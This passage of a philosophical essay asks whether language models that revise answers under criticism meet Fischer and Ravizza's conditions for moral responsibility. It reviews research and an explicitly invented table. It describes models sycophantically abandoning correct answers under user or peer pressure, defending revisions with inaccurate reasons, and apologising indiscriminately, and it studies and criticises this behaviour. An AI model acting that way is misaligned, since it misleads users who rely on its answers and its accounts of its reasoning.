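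Shapira and colleagues searched two small models for the 1,000 weights, out of several billion, that contributed most to unsupported concessions, and set those weights to zero. The models conceded less and kept nearly all their other abilities, but they also became less willing to correct a wrong answer when a reliable source gave the right one. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights they found were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original search with fresh examples.

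On this evidence, yielding to a user is partly the same process as learning from a source, so it resembles misplaced trust more than flattery. However, the reliable sources also only endorsed or questioned answers, so the shared weights may handle other people's verdicts, while arguments may depend on something else. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports a similar problem with an internal measure. A pattern of activity that seemed to represent sycophancy tracked agreement in general, including agreement with users who were right.

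Moral revisions may work in yet another way. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the same weights support excessive validation of a user's moral views. Pandey found that agreement on matters of opinion used the same attention heads but a different signal.

The four-way test still lacks an internal version. An experimenter could patch activations from the run with the irrelevant reason into the run with the sound one, and look for components whose contribution depends on whether the brother gave up the debt. For the model that revises when given either reason, this could show whether the reason reached the stage where the answer forms or whether the objection had already determined the answer.

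### People misreport their reasons too

A defender of the models could object that this standard is unfair, because people are often wrong about why they acted and we still hold them responsible for what they do. For example, a manager might sincerely say that she hired a man for his excellent references, when her record shows that she hires graduates of her old university whatever their references are like.

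The objection is right that a false explanation doesn't by itself violate Fischer and Ravizza's condition. They require the agent to act for a reason, and a person can do that while describing the reason badly or not at all. A model that withdraws its advice because the debt is gone meets this requirement even if it then thanks the woman for her insight into families.

But if the manager would have hired him with poor references, she didn't hire him for his good ones, however sincerely she believes she did. Similarly, human self-deception can excuse a model for explaining its revisions inaccurately, but not for revising just as often when the reason becomes irrelevant. It also doesn't make the model's explanation better evidence. If people's accounts of their reasons are unreliable, we should check those against behaviour too, and the check is much easier to run on a model.

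The two cases also differ in what the listener loses. The manager misdescribes herself, but her colleagues can still read the references. A model that defends its new answer by reporting that the hour hand is past the four misdescribes the clock, and a user who can't see the clock well may have asked where the hour hand is.

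## Which mechanism is being judged

Fischer and Ravizza count only scenarios in which the same kind of mechanism operates as in the actual case, and the replay tests mostly rest on the assumption that it does. But the same weights can produce an answer immediately or after a page of written reasoning, and they can produce it in the style of a blunt adviser or a flatterer. If these are different mechanisms, a replay with reasoning switched on is no evidence about a reply the model gave without it.

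### Telling mechanisms apart

Any process can be described as several different mechanisms. Suppose a man steals a watch from a shop after thinking for ten seconds. We could say the theft was produced by a working human brain, by ordinary deliberation, or by the deliberation of someone who wants a watch and sees no policeman nearby. The last description is too narrow. Under it, the man could never respond to a policeman, because any scenario with a policeman in it would involve a different mechanism. If mechanisms were defined that narrowly, nobody would be responsible for anything. The first description is too broad. A person whose decisions are steered by a scientist with electrodes still has a working human brain, and that brain would respond to reasons if the scientist stopped, so this description would count even the steered decisions as reasons-responsive.

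A wider kind of mechanism also brings in more scenarios. This makes weak reactivity easier to satisfy, since one scenario is enough, but it can make regular receptivity harder, because the extra scenarios have to fit into the same understandable pattern.

Fischer relies on clear cases instead of a rule to tell mechanisms apart, and he has never claimed to have solved this problem. In 2006 he listed the "puzzles associated with mechanism-individuation" among the challenges to the theory, though he doesn't think they are fatal. He tries to capture the clear cases with natural principles and accepts that the results may be uncomfortable in borderline cases, because responsibility itself is messy there. This is a fair defence for people, because the theory can draw on our long experience of telling ordinary deliberation from hypnosis. We have no comparable experience with language models, so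 the theory has few clear cases to draw on.

### Judging the agent instead

McKenna proposed in 2013 that we assess agents instead of mechanisms. The philosopher Carl Ginet had already suggested something similar, which Fischer discusses. On Ginet's version, we ask whether the agent, as he actually was at the time, would have recognised and acted on a suitable range of reasons to do otherwise. Jones passes this test even though Black stands ready to interfere, because Black would have had to change Jones to stop him, and we are judging Jones as he was. Fischer compares such cases to physical properties like solubility, since a sugar lump is soluble even if somebody would seal it in plastic the moment it came near water.

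The proposal is attractive because we blame people, not their deliberation. But Cyr and Tognazzini stress that in Fischer and Ravizza's theory the mechanism is primarily what is responsive to reasons, and the agent is responsive only derivatively.

Fischer is open to Ginet's idea but suspects that the old problem will return. We would need to know which changes leave us with "the agent as he actually was". If Jones had been drinking, for example, we could ask how he would have responded to a good reason while drunk, or how he would have responded with his usual faculties. The answers may differ, and we can't tell which one matters by talking about Jones instead of his deliberation.

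With a language model, it also isn't obvious what the agent is. A user who complains that the chatbot backed down could be complaining about the model's weights, the company's product or the assistant character. The same three are the main candidates for the mechanism.

### Candidates in a language model

The *weights* are the easiest candidate to identify, since two copies either contain the same numbers or they don't. But they are too broad for most purposes. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) used a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer or company gives a model, to assign a model various sycophantic personas. A control persona put accuracy first and did not change its position under social pressure. The same weights can therefore produce both kinds of reply, and judging the weights would mean judging all of these replies together.

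The *weights with a given system prompt* are closer to what a user interacts with, but the prompt might belong to the mechanism or to its circumstances. Cyr and Tognazzini discuss a principle on which a mechanism's responsiveness depends only on the agent's intrinsic properties. A person's character is intrinsic in this sense, while a manager's instructions are external. A model reads both the system prompt and the user's objection as text, and the prompt may function as either instructions or character. "Our customers are often in debt" gives the model a consideration to weigh with others. "Never contradict a customer" governs how the model treats every objection, so it works more like a character trait and has a better claim to be part of the mechanism.

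A third candidate is the *process that led to the reply*, including any step-by-step reasoning. This best fits Fischer's gloss of "mechanism" as "way". Two replies from the same weights and system prompt would then come from different mechanisms if the model reasoned in writing before only one of them.

The last candidate is the *assistant character*, the fairly stable personality that developers train a model to present. It would suit McKenna's approach, since it is the closest thing to a person in the conversation. But we identify a character by its behaviour, including how it takes criticism. If we dismissed every reply that caved without good reason as out of character, the assistant would pass the test whatever the model wrote.

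### One reply and several verdicts

Suppose a company's system prompt tells the model to be warm and supportive, and the company has switched written reasoning off. The woman with the unpaid loan objects that her brother told her to treat herself to a nice gift, and the model withdraws its advice. An experimenter then replays the conversation 100 times in each of four set-ups, once with this irrelevant reason and once with the sound one, that the brother told her to treat the money as a gift. Here are invented numbers of withdrawals:

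| System prompt | Written reasoning | Sound reason | Irrelevant reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | No | 93 | 89 |
| Supportive | Yes | 91 | 34 |
| Neutral | No | 72 | 41 |
| Neutral | Yes | 90 | 7 |

If the mechanism is the process that actually ran, only the first row counts, and the model fails because it withdraws its advice almost as readily for an irrelevant reason as for a sound one. If the mechanism is the weights, all four rows count. The model then easily satisfies weak reactivity, and its pattern of recognition is patchy but not hopeless. If the mechanism is the weights with the supportive prompt, the first two rows count, and the verdict depends on how much importance we give to each. If the mechanism is the assistant character, the result depends on whether the supportive and neutral assistants are the same character. If they are, the result is the same as for the weights.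 If they are two characters, it is the same as for the weights with the supportive prompt.

I think the first row is the right one to use here, because Fischer and Ravizza's theory concerns what actually produced the action, and the careful reasoning in the last row never took place. This is compatible with blaming people for failing to stop and think, because a hasty person could usually have decided to think for longer, and that decision is part of ordinary deliberation. In the example, the company made that decision. The wider kind of mechanism would be easier to defend for a model that sets the length of its own reasoning.

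Real models can differ this much between set-ups. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) asked four small models multiple-choice questions, replied to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and varied how much the model could write before its final answer. When OLMo-2 7B had to answer immediately, it never changed an answer. With up to 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 19.7% of its right answers and corrected 33.7% of its wrong ones. The first process seems unresponsive to criticism, while the second seems easily swayed but slightly sensitive to whether the original answer was right.

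Allowing Qwen3-4B longer replies mainly led it to correct more of its wrong answers. With at most 96 tokens, it abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%. The challenge lowered its accuracy by 1.3 points at the 96-token limit, a drop that could be due to chance, and raised it by 5.7 points at the 1,024-token limit. A test that allowed only short replies would have missed most of the model's ability to correct itself.

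### Four peers who agree

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which compares several ways of making models harder to sway. It tested 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects), GPQA (very hard science questions) and SimpleQA (questions about obscure facts, with no answer options).

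Each model first answered alone. Hussain and Nielbo then asked it the same question again and listed the answers that other AI assistants had supposedly given. Of the 19 conditions, one had no peers, five put increasing pressure on right answers, and one presented four peers who agreed on the right answer to a question the model had got wrong. The other twelve tested six remedies, each with wrong peers and with right ones.

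The table gives the percentage of right answers that models gave up for the peers' wrong one.

| Peers | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2 | 36.5 | 42.5 |
| Three wrong, one right | 15.3 | 46.0 | 54.9 |
| Four wrong, plain statement | 22.8 | 54.8 | 71.0 |
| Four wrong, "absolutely certain" | 18.6 | 48.2 | 58.3 |
| Four wrong, with a one-line rationale | 24.9 | 54.9 | 74.2 |

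Some of the right answers on the multiple-choice sets were lucky guesses, which a model has little reason to keep. But even when a model had kept its right answer against one wrong peer, four wrong peers got it to change that answer 14.7% of the time on MMLU and 34.4% of the time on GPQA.

Claiming certainty made the peers less persuasive on all three sets of questions, and in at least 21 of the 23 models. Adding a rationale made them slightly more persuasive on average. Hussain and Nielbo conclude that models treat a stated reason as evidence and a claim of certainty as grounds for suspicion. The conclusion about certainty is plausible, but the one about reasons is doubtful because the rationale was "It aligns with the standard interpretation", which could accompany any answer. If the small gain is real, it looks more like the behaviour of the invented model that gave way to any justification.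 The rationale also increased concessions in only 14 of the 23 models on MMLU and 12 on GPQA.

A model's size didn't predict how often it conceded to wrong peers, but its knowledge of the subject did. Models mostly kept their answers on subjects they knew well, and across the 57 MMLU subjects, the correlation between average accuracy and concessions to wrong peers was −0.92.

The prompts did not show the models their own first answers. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma changed its answer far more often when its first answer was hidden, so these rates may be higher than they would be in an ordinary conversation. The critics were also other AI systems, and a human user might have more or less influence than they did.

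### Shifting the threshold or adding a check

Five of the six remedies still required the model to answer at once. *Devil's Advocate* had one of the four peers give a different wrong answer. *Question Distillation* told the model to ignore how the others had framed their answers, *Empowered Persona* told it to act as a confident, independent expert, and *Reflection* told it to reconsider the question on its merits. Hussain and Nielbo designed the fifth, *Anchored Reconsideration*, to avoid making the model merely stubborn. Like the instruction Basta and colleagues tested, it allowed the model to change its answer only for a specific reason. The sixth remedy, *Reasoning First*, had the model reason in writing for up to 2,048 tokens before answering.

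The next table gives the results on MMLU. Resistance is the share of right answers that a model kept against four wrong peers. Hussain and Nielbo call the correction rate "Receptivity" and measured it with four peers who had the right answer. The last two columns convert these averages into sensitivity and bias, counting every lost right answer as a concession.

| Remedy | Resistance (%) | Correction rate (%) | d' | c |
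|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9 | 59.6 | 0.91 | 0.21 |
| Devil's Advocate | 76.4 | 55.9 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| Question Distillation | 80.0 | 53.8 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| Empowered Persona | 79.4 | 50.1 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | 79.8 | 48.9 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Reflection | 82.8 | 44.3 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Reasoning First | 77.5 | 61.8 | 1.06 | 0.23 |

All five quick-answer remedies raised resistance and lowered the correction rate. Reflection raised resistance by 7.9 points and lowered correction by 15.3 points. When Hussain and Nielbo plotted resistance against correction, the five remedies and the untreated models fell close to a single line on each set of questions (R² between 0.80 and 0.90). In signal detection terms, the remedies made the models less ready to concede without making them better at telling right peers from wrong ones.

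Reasoning First was the only remedy that raised both resistance and the correction rate, though neither gain was statistically significant on MMLU as a whole. In 20 MMLU subjects, such as mathematics, physics and formal logic, a model can usually derive the answer from the question and general principles. In those subjects, reasoning raised resistance from 70.7% to 77.9% and the correction rate from 62.9% to 72.5%. As a result, d' rose from 0.87 to 1.37, while c barely changed. In the other 37 subjects, which depend more on recall, d' stayed at about 0.91. On GPQA and SimpleQA, reasoning raised resistance but lowered the correction rate, much as the quick remedies did.

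Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after they had seen the general pattern, which makes it easier to find a difference that isn't there. When they checked the division, a rater who knew only the written criterion agreed on 56 of the 57 subjects, and the contrast appeared again in each half of the list. But the size of the gain in corrections is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.4 to 19.2 points.

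One interpretation is that an instruction makes the same mechanism more or less likely to produce a concession, while reasoning engages a different mechanism. A model that has to answer at once has only its first inclination and the peers' answer to go on. Telling it to be firm makes it favour its inclination whether or not the peers are right. A model that works through an equation gets an independent result to check both answers against.

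Lee's experiments offer some support for this. For each of three models, Lee trained a probe on internal activations from just after the challenge to distinguish wrong answers the model would keep from those it would correct. The same probe helped to predict which right answers the model would abandon when replies were short, even after allowing for the model's initial confidence, but added nothing when replies were long. The activations preceded the reply, so the difference must have arisen from what the model wrote afterwards. A single tendency to change the answer seems to drive both good and bad revisions when replies are short, but not when they are long.

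Lee also altered activations in Qwen3-4B while making it answer immediately. The strongest setting cut the rate at which the model abandoned right answers from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut the rate of corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%. This would be expected if the quick process had one threshold for all revisions.

### Against a second mechanism

Hussain and Nielbo did not test the models with reasoning but without peers. They sorted the questions by the models' quick answers, and a model that gets an equation wrong when answering quickly may well solve it by reasoning, without seeing anyone else's answer. Some of the extra corrections could therefore have nothing to do with the peers. The model would still be able to check its answer, but the experiment wouldn't show that it had used this ability to assess a criticism.

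The check may not be very independent either, because the peers' answers stayed in the prompt while the model reasoned. Islam and colleagues found that a user's claim can shift a model's written reasoning towards the user's answer. For a real check, the model would need to finish its derivation before seeing the peers' answers. Hussain and Nielbo recommend building systems this way, though they haven't tested it.

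Adding steps also may not produce a different kind of mechanism. Someone who does a sum in her head and then on paper uses ordinary deliberation both times, only more carefully the second time. The mechanisms in Fischer's clear cases differ much more than that.

Finally, reasoning helped only where the models could derive the answer. If written reasoning is a separate kind of mechanism, that kind includes the reasoning on GPQA and SimpleQA, where it did no better than an instruction. We could define the kind more narrowly as reasoning that reaches a sound derivation, but then it would succeed by definition, just as the assistant would if we dismissed its failures as out of character.

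I think these objections leave the question open, but they don't justify pooling results from the two processes. An experimenter can report results with reasoning separately from results without it and let readers decide whether one mechanism or two produced them. Pooling makes no difference if the patterns are alike for a given model and subject, but if they differ, the average would not describe either process accurately.

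### Checking a moral answer

Hussain and Nielbo's recall group includes the MMLU subjects on moral disputes, moral scenarios and business ethics. Nikeghbal and colleagues found more concessions on moral disputes than on any other subject. These results are weak evidence that reasoning can't provide a check on moral answers, because the recall group's figures are averages over 37 subjects, most of which have nothing to do with ethics, and a multiple-choice exam is a poor test of moral reasoning.

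A model can derive parts of a moral answer. If a gift creates no debt and the brother made the loan a gift, then the woman owes him nothing. A model can check this step regardless of who proposes it. It can't derive the first premise from anything much more certain, but hardly anybody disputes that premise. When real considerations conflict, for instance when repaying the money would embarrass the brother, no derivation settles the answer, and a model that reasons for longer may only produce a more elaborate defence of the answer it was already likely to give.

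A model could also check its consistency by working out what it would advise if the brother were asking, or if the woman had argued for speaking up. *SWAY* (2026) reports an experiment with six models on moral judgments, preferences and debates, in which the user's wording presupposed a view. Leading the models through counterfactual reasoning cut their tendency to follow the wording to near zero in most cases. Simply telling them not to be sycophantic sometimes backfired, making Llama agree with users more and Claude Haiku and Claude Opus disagree with them more.

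This kind of check detects pressure better than it detects error, since a model that always overlooks promises would pass it. Philosophers often test a moral principle by comparing it with judgments about clear cases and adjusting each to fit the other, which John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. That could expose the blind spot if the model judged some cases about promises correctly. But the principle and the judgments come from the same weights, so an error in training could affect both. Although arithmetic also comes from the weights, a mistake in a sum usually produces a contradiction somewhere, while a moral mistake often doesn't.

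A more modest check would be for the model to commit, before it reads the woman's objection, to a list of facts that would change its advice, such as the brother having forgiven the debt or her being unable to afford the repayment. It could then compare the objection with the list. "Families don't work like that" would match nothing on it. The list would sometimes omit a good reason, so the model should be able to add to it, but it would have to explain why the new item belonged. An experimenter could test whether this raises d' or only makes the model more stubborn.

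### Training for resistance and acceptance together

Training changes a model's weights, but an instruction does not. If the weights are the mechanism, training gives the model a new mechanism, and failures from before training are no longer evidence about the new one. Whether the new mechanism could be the model's own, given that someone else installed it, is a separate question.

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) describes *persuasion-balanced training*, the best-known early attempt to train for both aims. Two small models debated trivia questions for up to four turns, with several alternative replies at each turn, so every debate branched into a tree. A reply scored a point if its answer was right, plus the points of all the replies that followed from it. Training then favoured the higher-scoring of two alternative replies.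 Since the tree included arguments for both right and wrong answers, the higher-scoring reply was sometimes a refusal to change answers and sometimes a concession.

They compared this with training on only one kind of example. Here are the results for Llama 3.1 70B on new debates, half of which pushed a right answer towards a wrong one and half the reverse:

| Training | Right answers kept (%) | Wrong answers corrected (%) |
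|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 61.5 |
| Acceptance only | 41.7 | 66.2 |
| Resistance only | 50.7 | 13.7 |
| Both | 80.4 | 68.7 |

Training for resistance alone nearly eliminated the model's ability to accept corrections and didn't improve its resistance on this test. Some of these runs produced models that refused to answer questions at all. Training the model both to resist and to accept corrections improved both abilities.

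Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then examined what determined whether a smaller model with this training, Llama 3.1 8B, would switch answers. They could predict about 96% of its decisions from just the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident either party sounded made no significant difference, which is a good sign. But they didn't measure how good the arguments were, so the model may have been checking whether an answer was plausible without assessing the case for it.

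These results complicate Hussain and Nielbo's claim that a model needs new information to improve on both counts. Trivia answers can rarely be worked out by reasoning, and the training seems to have taught the models to make better use of what they already knew. But the test debates came from the same procedure as the training debates, which probably inflated the result.

Later work has been less encouraging. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four models to keep right answers when a user merely insisted on a wrong one, to correct wrong answers when given a reference note with real evidence, or to do both. On a set of fact-checking questions, training Llama 3.1 8B only to withstand pressure reduced unsupported concessions by 32.9 points but also reduced corrections based on the note by 53.7 points. Training for both helped, but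 in seven of the 16 combinations of model and question set, the two abilities still did not improve together.

Ma and colleagues also looked for the components inside each model that contributed most to yielding to pressure and to updating on evidence. On one set of questions, between 32 and 45 of the top 50 neurons were the same for both. If we told mechanisms apart by their parts, this would suggest that one mechanism handles both kinds of revision, as Shapira and colleagues' finding of shared weights did. The overlap might also reflect more general machinery, such as that for replacing any answer with another. Lee's results raise the possibility that the overlap would matter less if the models could reason at length.

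Rewarding only the final result hasn't removed the problem either. In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) trained models on questions that came with other agents' answers, let them reason freely and rewarded them for being right. This gave the best overall performance of the methods they tried, but the presence of peers lowered the trained models' accuracy more than it had lowered the original models'. A model that has become much better at answering alone has more accuracy to lose, so the larger drop doesn't mean that training made it worse at handling peers in every respect.

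Training on written criticism carries a related risk. A developer can teach a model to use critiques by showing it an answer, a critique and an improved answer. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that the model may learn to follow all critiques, including wrong ones. If every critique in the training data is sound, a model that always complies will fit the data as well as one that first checks whether the critic is right.

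## Ownership, responsibility and what responsiveness would show

A developer who trains a model to weigh criticism well may produce a process that responds to reasons as reliably as a careful person does. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, this would supply only half of guidance control, because the agent must also make the process its own by taking responsibility for it. In *Responsibility and Control*, taking responsibility has three parts:

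1. The agent sees itself as the source of its behaviour, so that its choices make a difference to what happens.
2. The agent accepts that it is a fair target of other people's reactions to what it does, such as resentment and gratitude.
3. The agent holds both of these views on suitable evidence.

This need not be a conscious decision. Children usually come to see themselves this way gradually, as adults praise and scold them and as they notice the effects of their choices. Someone who has taken responsibility for ordinary deliberation doesn't have to do so again for each decision it produces.

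### Phil and the beings without emotions

The first two parts make responsibility depend on what agents think of themselves, and Mele doubts that it does. He imagines Phil, a philosopher who has decided after long reflection that determinism is true and responsibility is a useful myth. Phil still cares about his own and other people's well-being, and still praises and blames people to encourage them to behave better. He fails the second part because he doesn't believe that anyone deserves resentment. Yet he acts as deliberately as anybody else, and seems just as fair a target for resentment.

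Fischer and Ravizza reply that Phil is not responsible. They compare him to an addict who takes a drug because he knows he can't resist it, and to a sailor who knows that his rudder is broken. Both are passive about what happens next, and in their view Phil is too, because he doesn't see his behaviour as an exercise of freedom. The comparison is strained because the addict and the sailor lack control, whereas Phil has it and lacks only a belief about how others are entitled to feel about his use of it. Fischer and Ravizza admit that their reply is incomplete and that the intuition behind it is hard to argue for. They also soften their conclusion by allowing that Phil may be a good target for sanctions, incentives and attitudes similar to blame.

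Mele also asks about an isolated community of beings who have no emotions. They never resent anyone and don't expect resentment, but they may want others to fare well and have beliefs about what they morally ought to do. Fischer and Ravizza answer that whether these beings are responsible depends on what "responsible" means. Their working hypothesis comes from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who explained responsibility through emotional reactions such as resentment. On another view, the "ledger" view, someone is responsible if they are open to judgments of right and wrong, whether or not anybody feels anything about those judgments. The emotionless beings could be responsible in this sense, provided they saw themselves as open to such judgments.

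The ledger view is more promising for language models, because nobody has established that they have feelings. It would only require a model to regard itself as open to the judgment that its advice was wrong.

### Statements that training produced

Models readily write sentences that fit the first two parts. After withdrawing its advice about the loan, a model might write, "I made a mistake, and I take responsibility for it." But the developer could as easily have trained it to write that it is only a program and isn't responsible for anything. If such sentences settled whether a model is responsible, a company could make its model responsible, or excuse it, by training it to write different ones. The verdict on Phil strengthens this worry, because a model that sincerely shared Phil's view of itself could never be responsible, however well it responded to reasons.

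Better evidence for the first part would be that a model can tell what it did from what it didn't do. Some models do this badly. In Wang and Koch's experiment, the prompt presented a planted view as the model's own earlier answer. GPT-4o usually adopted the view, apparently accepting that it had written it. GPT-5.4 seldom adopted it, but a model can also resist a planted view because it is sure of its original one, without noticing that the planted view isn't its own.

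Apologies bear on the second part only if the model apologises when it is at fault and not otherwise. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, observes that models often use "You're right", "That's a great new point" and "I apologize for my earlier error" interchangeably. When asked for a room with no elephant, some image models drew an elephant, apologised when the user complained, and then drew another one.

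An experimenter could test apologies separately from revisions. Suppose the woman mentions for the first time that her brother called the money a gift. The model should revise its advice, but it has nothing to apologise for, because she hadn't told it. If she had mentioned the gift in her first message and the model had overlooked it, it should apologise as well. If a model apologised equally often in both cases, its apologies would not be evidence that it accepts blame for its mistakes.

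The third part, that an agent's view of itself must rest on evidence, is the hardest for a trained model to meet. Fischer and Ravizza included it partly to exclude a person whose view of himself had been implanted electronically. Training looks somewhat like implantation, since the developer adjusts the weights until the model produces the right sentences. But parents also train children to say sorry before the children understand why. A child's view of herself comes to rest on evidence later, when she sees what her choices do and how people respond to them.

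It matters whether the model's view of itself would change with the evidence. To test this, an experimenter could replay the conversation about the loan with a note explaining that a company filter, not the model, had written the previous reply. A model that took the blame for that reply anyway would be repeating a trained phrase. If it accepted blame only for its own replies, it would be using evidence about who wrote what. That would still not satisfy the third part, because an agent also needs grounds for thinking that others may fairly blame it. Since the model keeps nothing from the conversation, any lasting view of itself has to be in the weights that the developer set.

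### Training as manipulation

Some people would say that all this is beside the point, because training is a form of manipulation. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If somebody installs the process that produces an agent's actions, and the agent has not consented, the actions are not the agent's own.
2. Developers install the process that produces a model's replies, and the model has not consented.
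3. So the replies are not the model's own, however well the process responds to reasons.

Michael Bratman gives a reason to doubt the first premise. He imagines that a neurosurgeon secretly operates on him and gives him a new hierarchy of desires, in which he wants certain things and also wants those desires to guide him. The hierarchy is strongly responsive to reasons for and against it. Bratman says the surgeon has behaved badly but may still have created a responsible agent. He suspects that our verdict depends on what we take reasons to be. If a person's reasons come from his own aims, the surgeon has tampered with their source, but if reasons are objective, responding strongly to them may be enough to make him responsible.

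Fischer and Ravizza answer with the example of Mary, a lifelong supporter of abortion rights. A surgeon secretly gives her preferences against abortion, and she would change her mind again if she recognised good reason to. They think Mary isn't responsible for acting on these preferences, even if reasons are objective, because it matters how a person came to be connected to those reasons. But on their view she could come to own the new preferences and become responsible later, perhaps soon after the operation, by learning what had happened and accepting them.

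Fischer and Ravizza use cases of drunkenness to argue that responsibility depends on history. Two drunk people may be equally out of control, yet only one is responsible, because of how each became drunk. Bratman objects that this shows only that history matters when people are *not* responsive to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza concede that the cases aren't decisive, but they find it odd that history should matter only in such cases.

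Mary's case is persuasive largely because she lost her settled values. A model in its original training has none to lose, and Fischer treats such cases differently. *Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen, 2023) discusses Fischer's verdicts on two stories by the philosopher Derk Pereboom, in which a man called Plum kills someone for selfish reasons. In one, neuroscientists manipulate Plum when he is an adult, and Fischer denies that he is responsible. In the other, they program him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly, and Fischer says that the mechanisms may still be Plum's own.

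By that standard, it matters what the training changed. Training that first gives a model its way of handling objections resembles the programming of the infant Plum. Retraining an outspoken assistant to agree with customers would look more like Mary's operation, assuming the assistant had values in the first place. The mechanism would not automatically become the model's own in either case. A newly released model has not had the years that Plum had to take responsibility for his mechanism.

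Gudmunsen rejects Fischer's distinction and holds that design usually undermines autonomy too. The key premise is that an agent can't be responsible for an action whose causal source is *another agent's* action. An action's causal source is roughly the factor on which it most reliably depends. Parents and friends influence us but seldom control enough of what we do to be the source of most of it, whereas a designer often does. The designer needn't have intended the result, so the argument could cover a tendency to flatter users that no developer wanted.

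According to Gudmunsen's thesis, a moral agent must have intentional states (states that are about something, such as beliefs), respond adequately to moral reasons, and be autonomous, but need not be conscious. On this account, existing artificial systems normally can't both respond to moral reasons and be autonomous. For example, an imaginary machine that applies a database of human moral decisions to new situations responds to moral reasons, but only by deferring to the people whose decisions it copies. Gudmunsen therefore recommends letting artificial agents evolve, so that no designer is the source of what they do.

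The best objection is that the origin of a process seems irrelevant if the process is the same. Suppose two models have identical weights, one because a developer trained it and the other by accident. They would give the same advice and revise it for the same reasons, yet Gudmunsen has to accept that only the accidental one could be responsible. Many compatibilists would take this as a reason to reject the premise.

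The developer is also not obviously the causal source of a good revision. If a model nearly always withdraws its advice when the brother has forgiven the debt, and rarely does when he hasn't, the revision depends on that fact, which the developer knew nothing about, and on how the model handles it. A model that adopts whatever its users urge has a weaker claim to own its revisions, because the most reliable cause of each concession is the user, who is another agent.

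### From responsiveness to responsibility

Philosophers disagree about how much closer a model would be to being responsible if its revisions followed reasons. Some deny that a model's revisions could follow reasons at all.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that responsibility requires the ability to commit oneself. This ability requires states that mean something to the agent itself and the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own. Keshet's key premise is that language models have neither. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken if there isn't one, but a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is only faulty, because the reading means something only to the people who use it. Keshet thinks models are like the thermometer, and that drawing words at random from learned probabilities isn't choosing. Keshet adds that models fail even Fischer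 and Ravizza's kind of test, because statistical correlations, not reasons, govern their output.

The fact that a statistical process produces a model's revisions doesn't show that the model has no reasons for them. Cells firing in a brain govern what a person says, and we don't conclude that she had no reasons for saying it. A statistical process can likewise produce revisions that depend on whether a debt exists, and only experiments can show whether a particular model's revisions do.

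Keshet's point about commitment is harder to answer. A model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and defend breaking them in another. Because it has no memory of the first conversation, it can't detect the conflict or reconcile the two statements. An experimenter could put both statements into one conversation and check whether the model withdraws one or explains the difference. But Keshet would regard a successful answer as a simulation of commitment. The dispute would then be about whether the model's states mean anything to it, and no pattern of revisions could resolve that.

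Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, takes almost the opposite view. Porter's key premise, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that an agent has the relevant kind of freedom if it deliberates, acts on its values and adjusts to reasons, wherever those values came from. Porter tested four models, with randomness in their replies turned off, on a case in which an automated car could either kill two pedestrians or drive off a cliff and kill its passenger. All four models sacrificed the passenger, but changed their decision when Porter made the passenger the model's "mother". Porter then increased the number of pedestrians until each model would sacrifice her, and repeated this with friends pleading and judging the decision.

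| Model | Pedestrians needed | Pedestrians needed with friends pleading |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8 | 10 |
| o1-preview | 3 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 | 500 |
| Claude Opus | 5 | 30 |

Porter counts these shifts as responsiveness to reasons. Yet the friends' pleading saved no additional lives, and it is hard to see how it could justify letting 480 more pedestrians die. When Porter asked the models to review their decisions, all four identified inconsistencies, and Porter reports that they recognised social pressure as an undue influence, but only two proposed to recalibrate their approach. Porter had said the hypothesis would be false if the models' decisions stayed the same whatever happened, but a model that gave in to everybody would pass that test. The experiment therefore gives little support to the conclusion, even if Dennett's premise is true.

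Semler (2025) makes a more demanding case for agents without consciousness in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. Suppose Aleks can get home quickly by taking a path on which he would injure a bystander. To respond to moral reasons, he has to notice that the injury is morally relevant, treat it as counting against that path, and be able to choose another path because of it. Semler calls the last ability "regulative control", although it is closer to what Fischer and Ravizza call reactivity. The key premise is that an agent has to obtain and use moral information, with or without feelings. An agent that has never felt pain could know that pain is bad for people and that they want it to stop, and help them for that reason.

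The philosopher Carissa Véliz objects that an agent needs at least some sense of what pleasure and pain are like. Semler replies that we often understand harms far outside our own experience. People who have never been refugees can understand why it matters that someone is one, and we know that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer even though we can't imagine its suffering. But in these examples, the people who understand the harm have all felt something themselves, so, as Semler acknowledges, the examples can't show that moral understanding is possible without any experience at all.

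Semler also concedes that the argument won't persuade anyone who puts emotions at the centre of responsibility, as Strawson did. The ledger view would give an agent without feelings a better claim to responsibility. The argument is about what is possible, and Semler does not count simple chatbots as moral agents.

Fleig-Goldstein proposes a test that avoids the question of consciousness. Its key premise is that a system is committed to a norm if and only if it keeps doing as well as its limitations allow when those limitations change. Commitments can vary in strength. A vegan who eats meat whenever a restaurant has nothing else is committed, but less strongly than one who would eat it only if she were starving on an island. A system is accountable when its commitment is strong enough that only excusable or forgivable limitations make it fail. A driver who misses a speed sign because another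 car is passing dangerously has an excuse. If he misses it because he is upset about work, the failure is only forgivable, so he deserves a ticket but can keep his licence.

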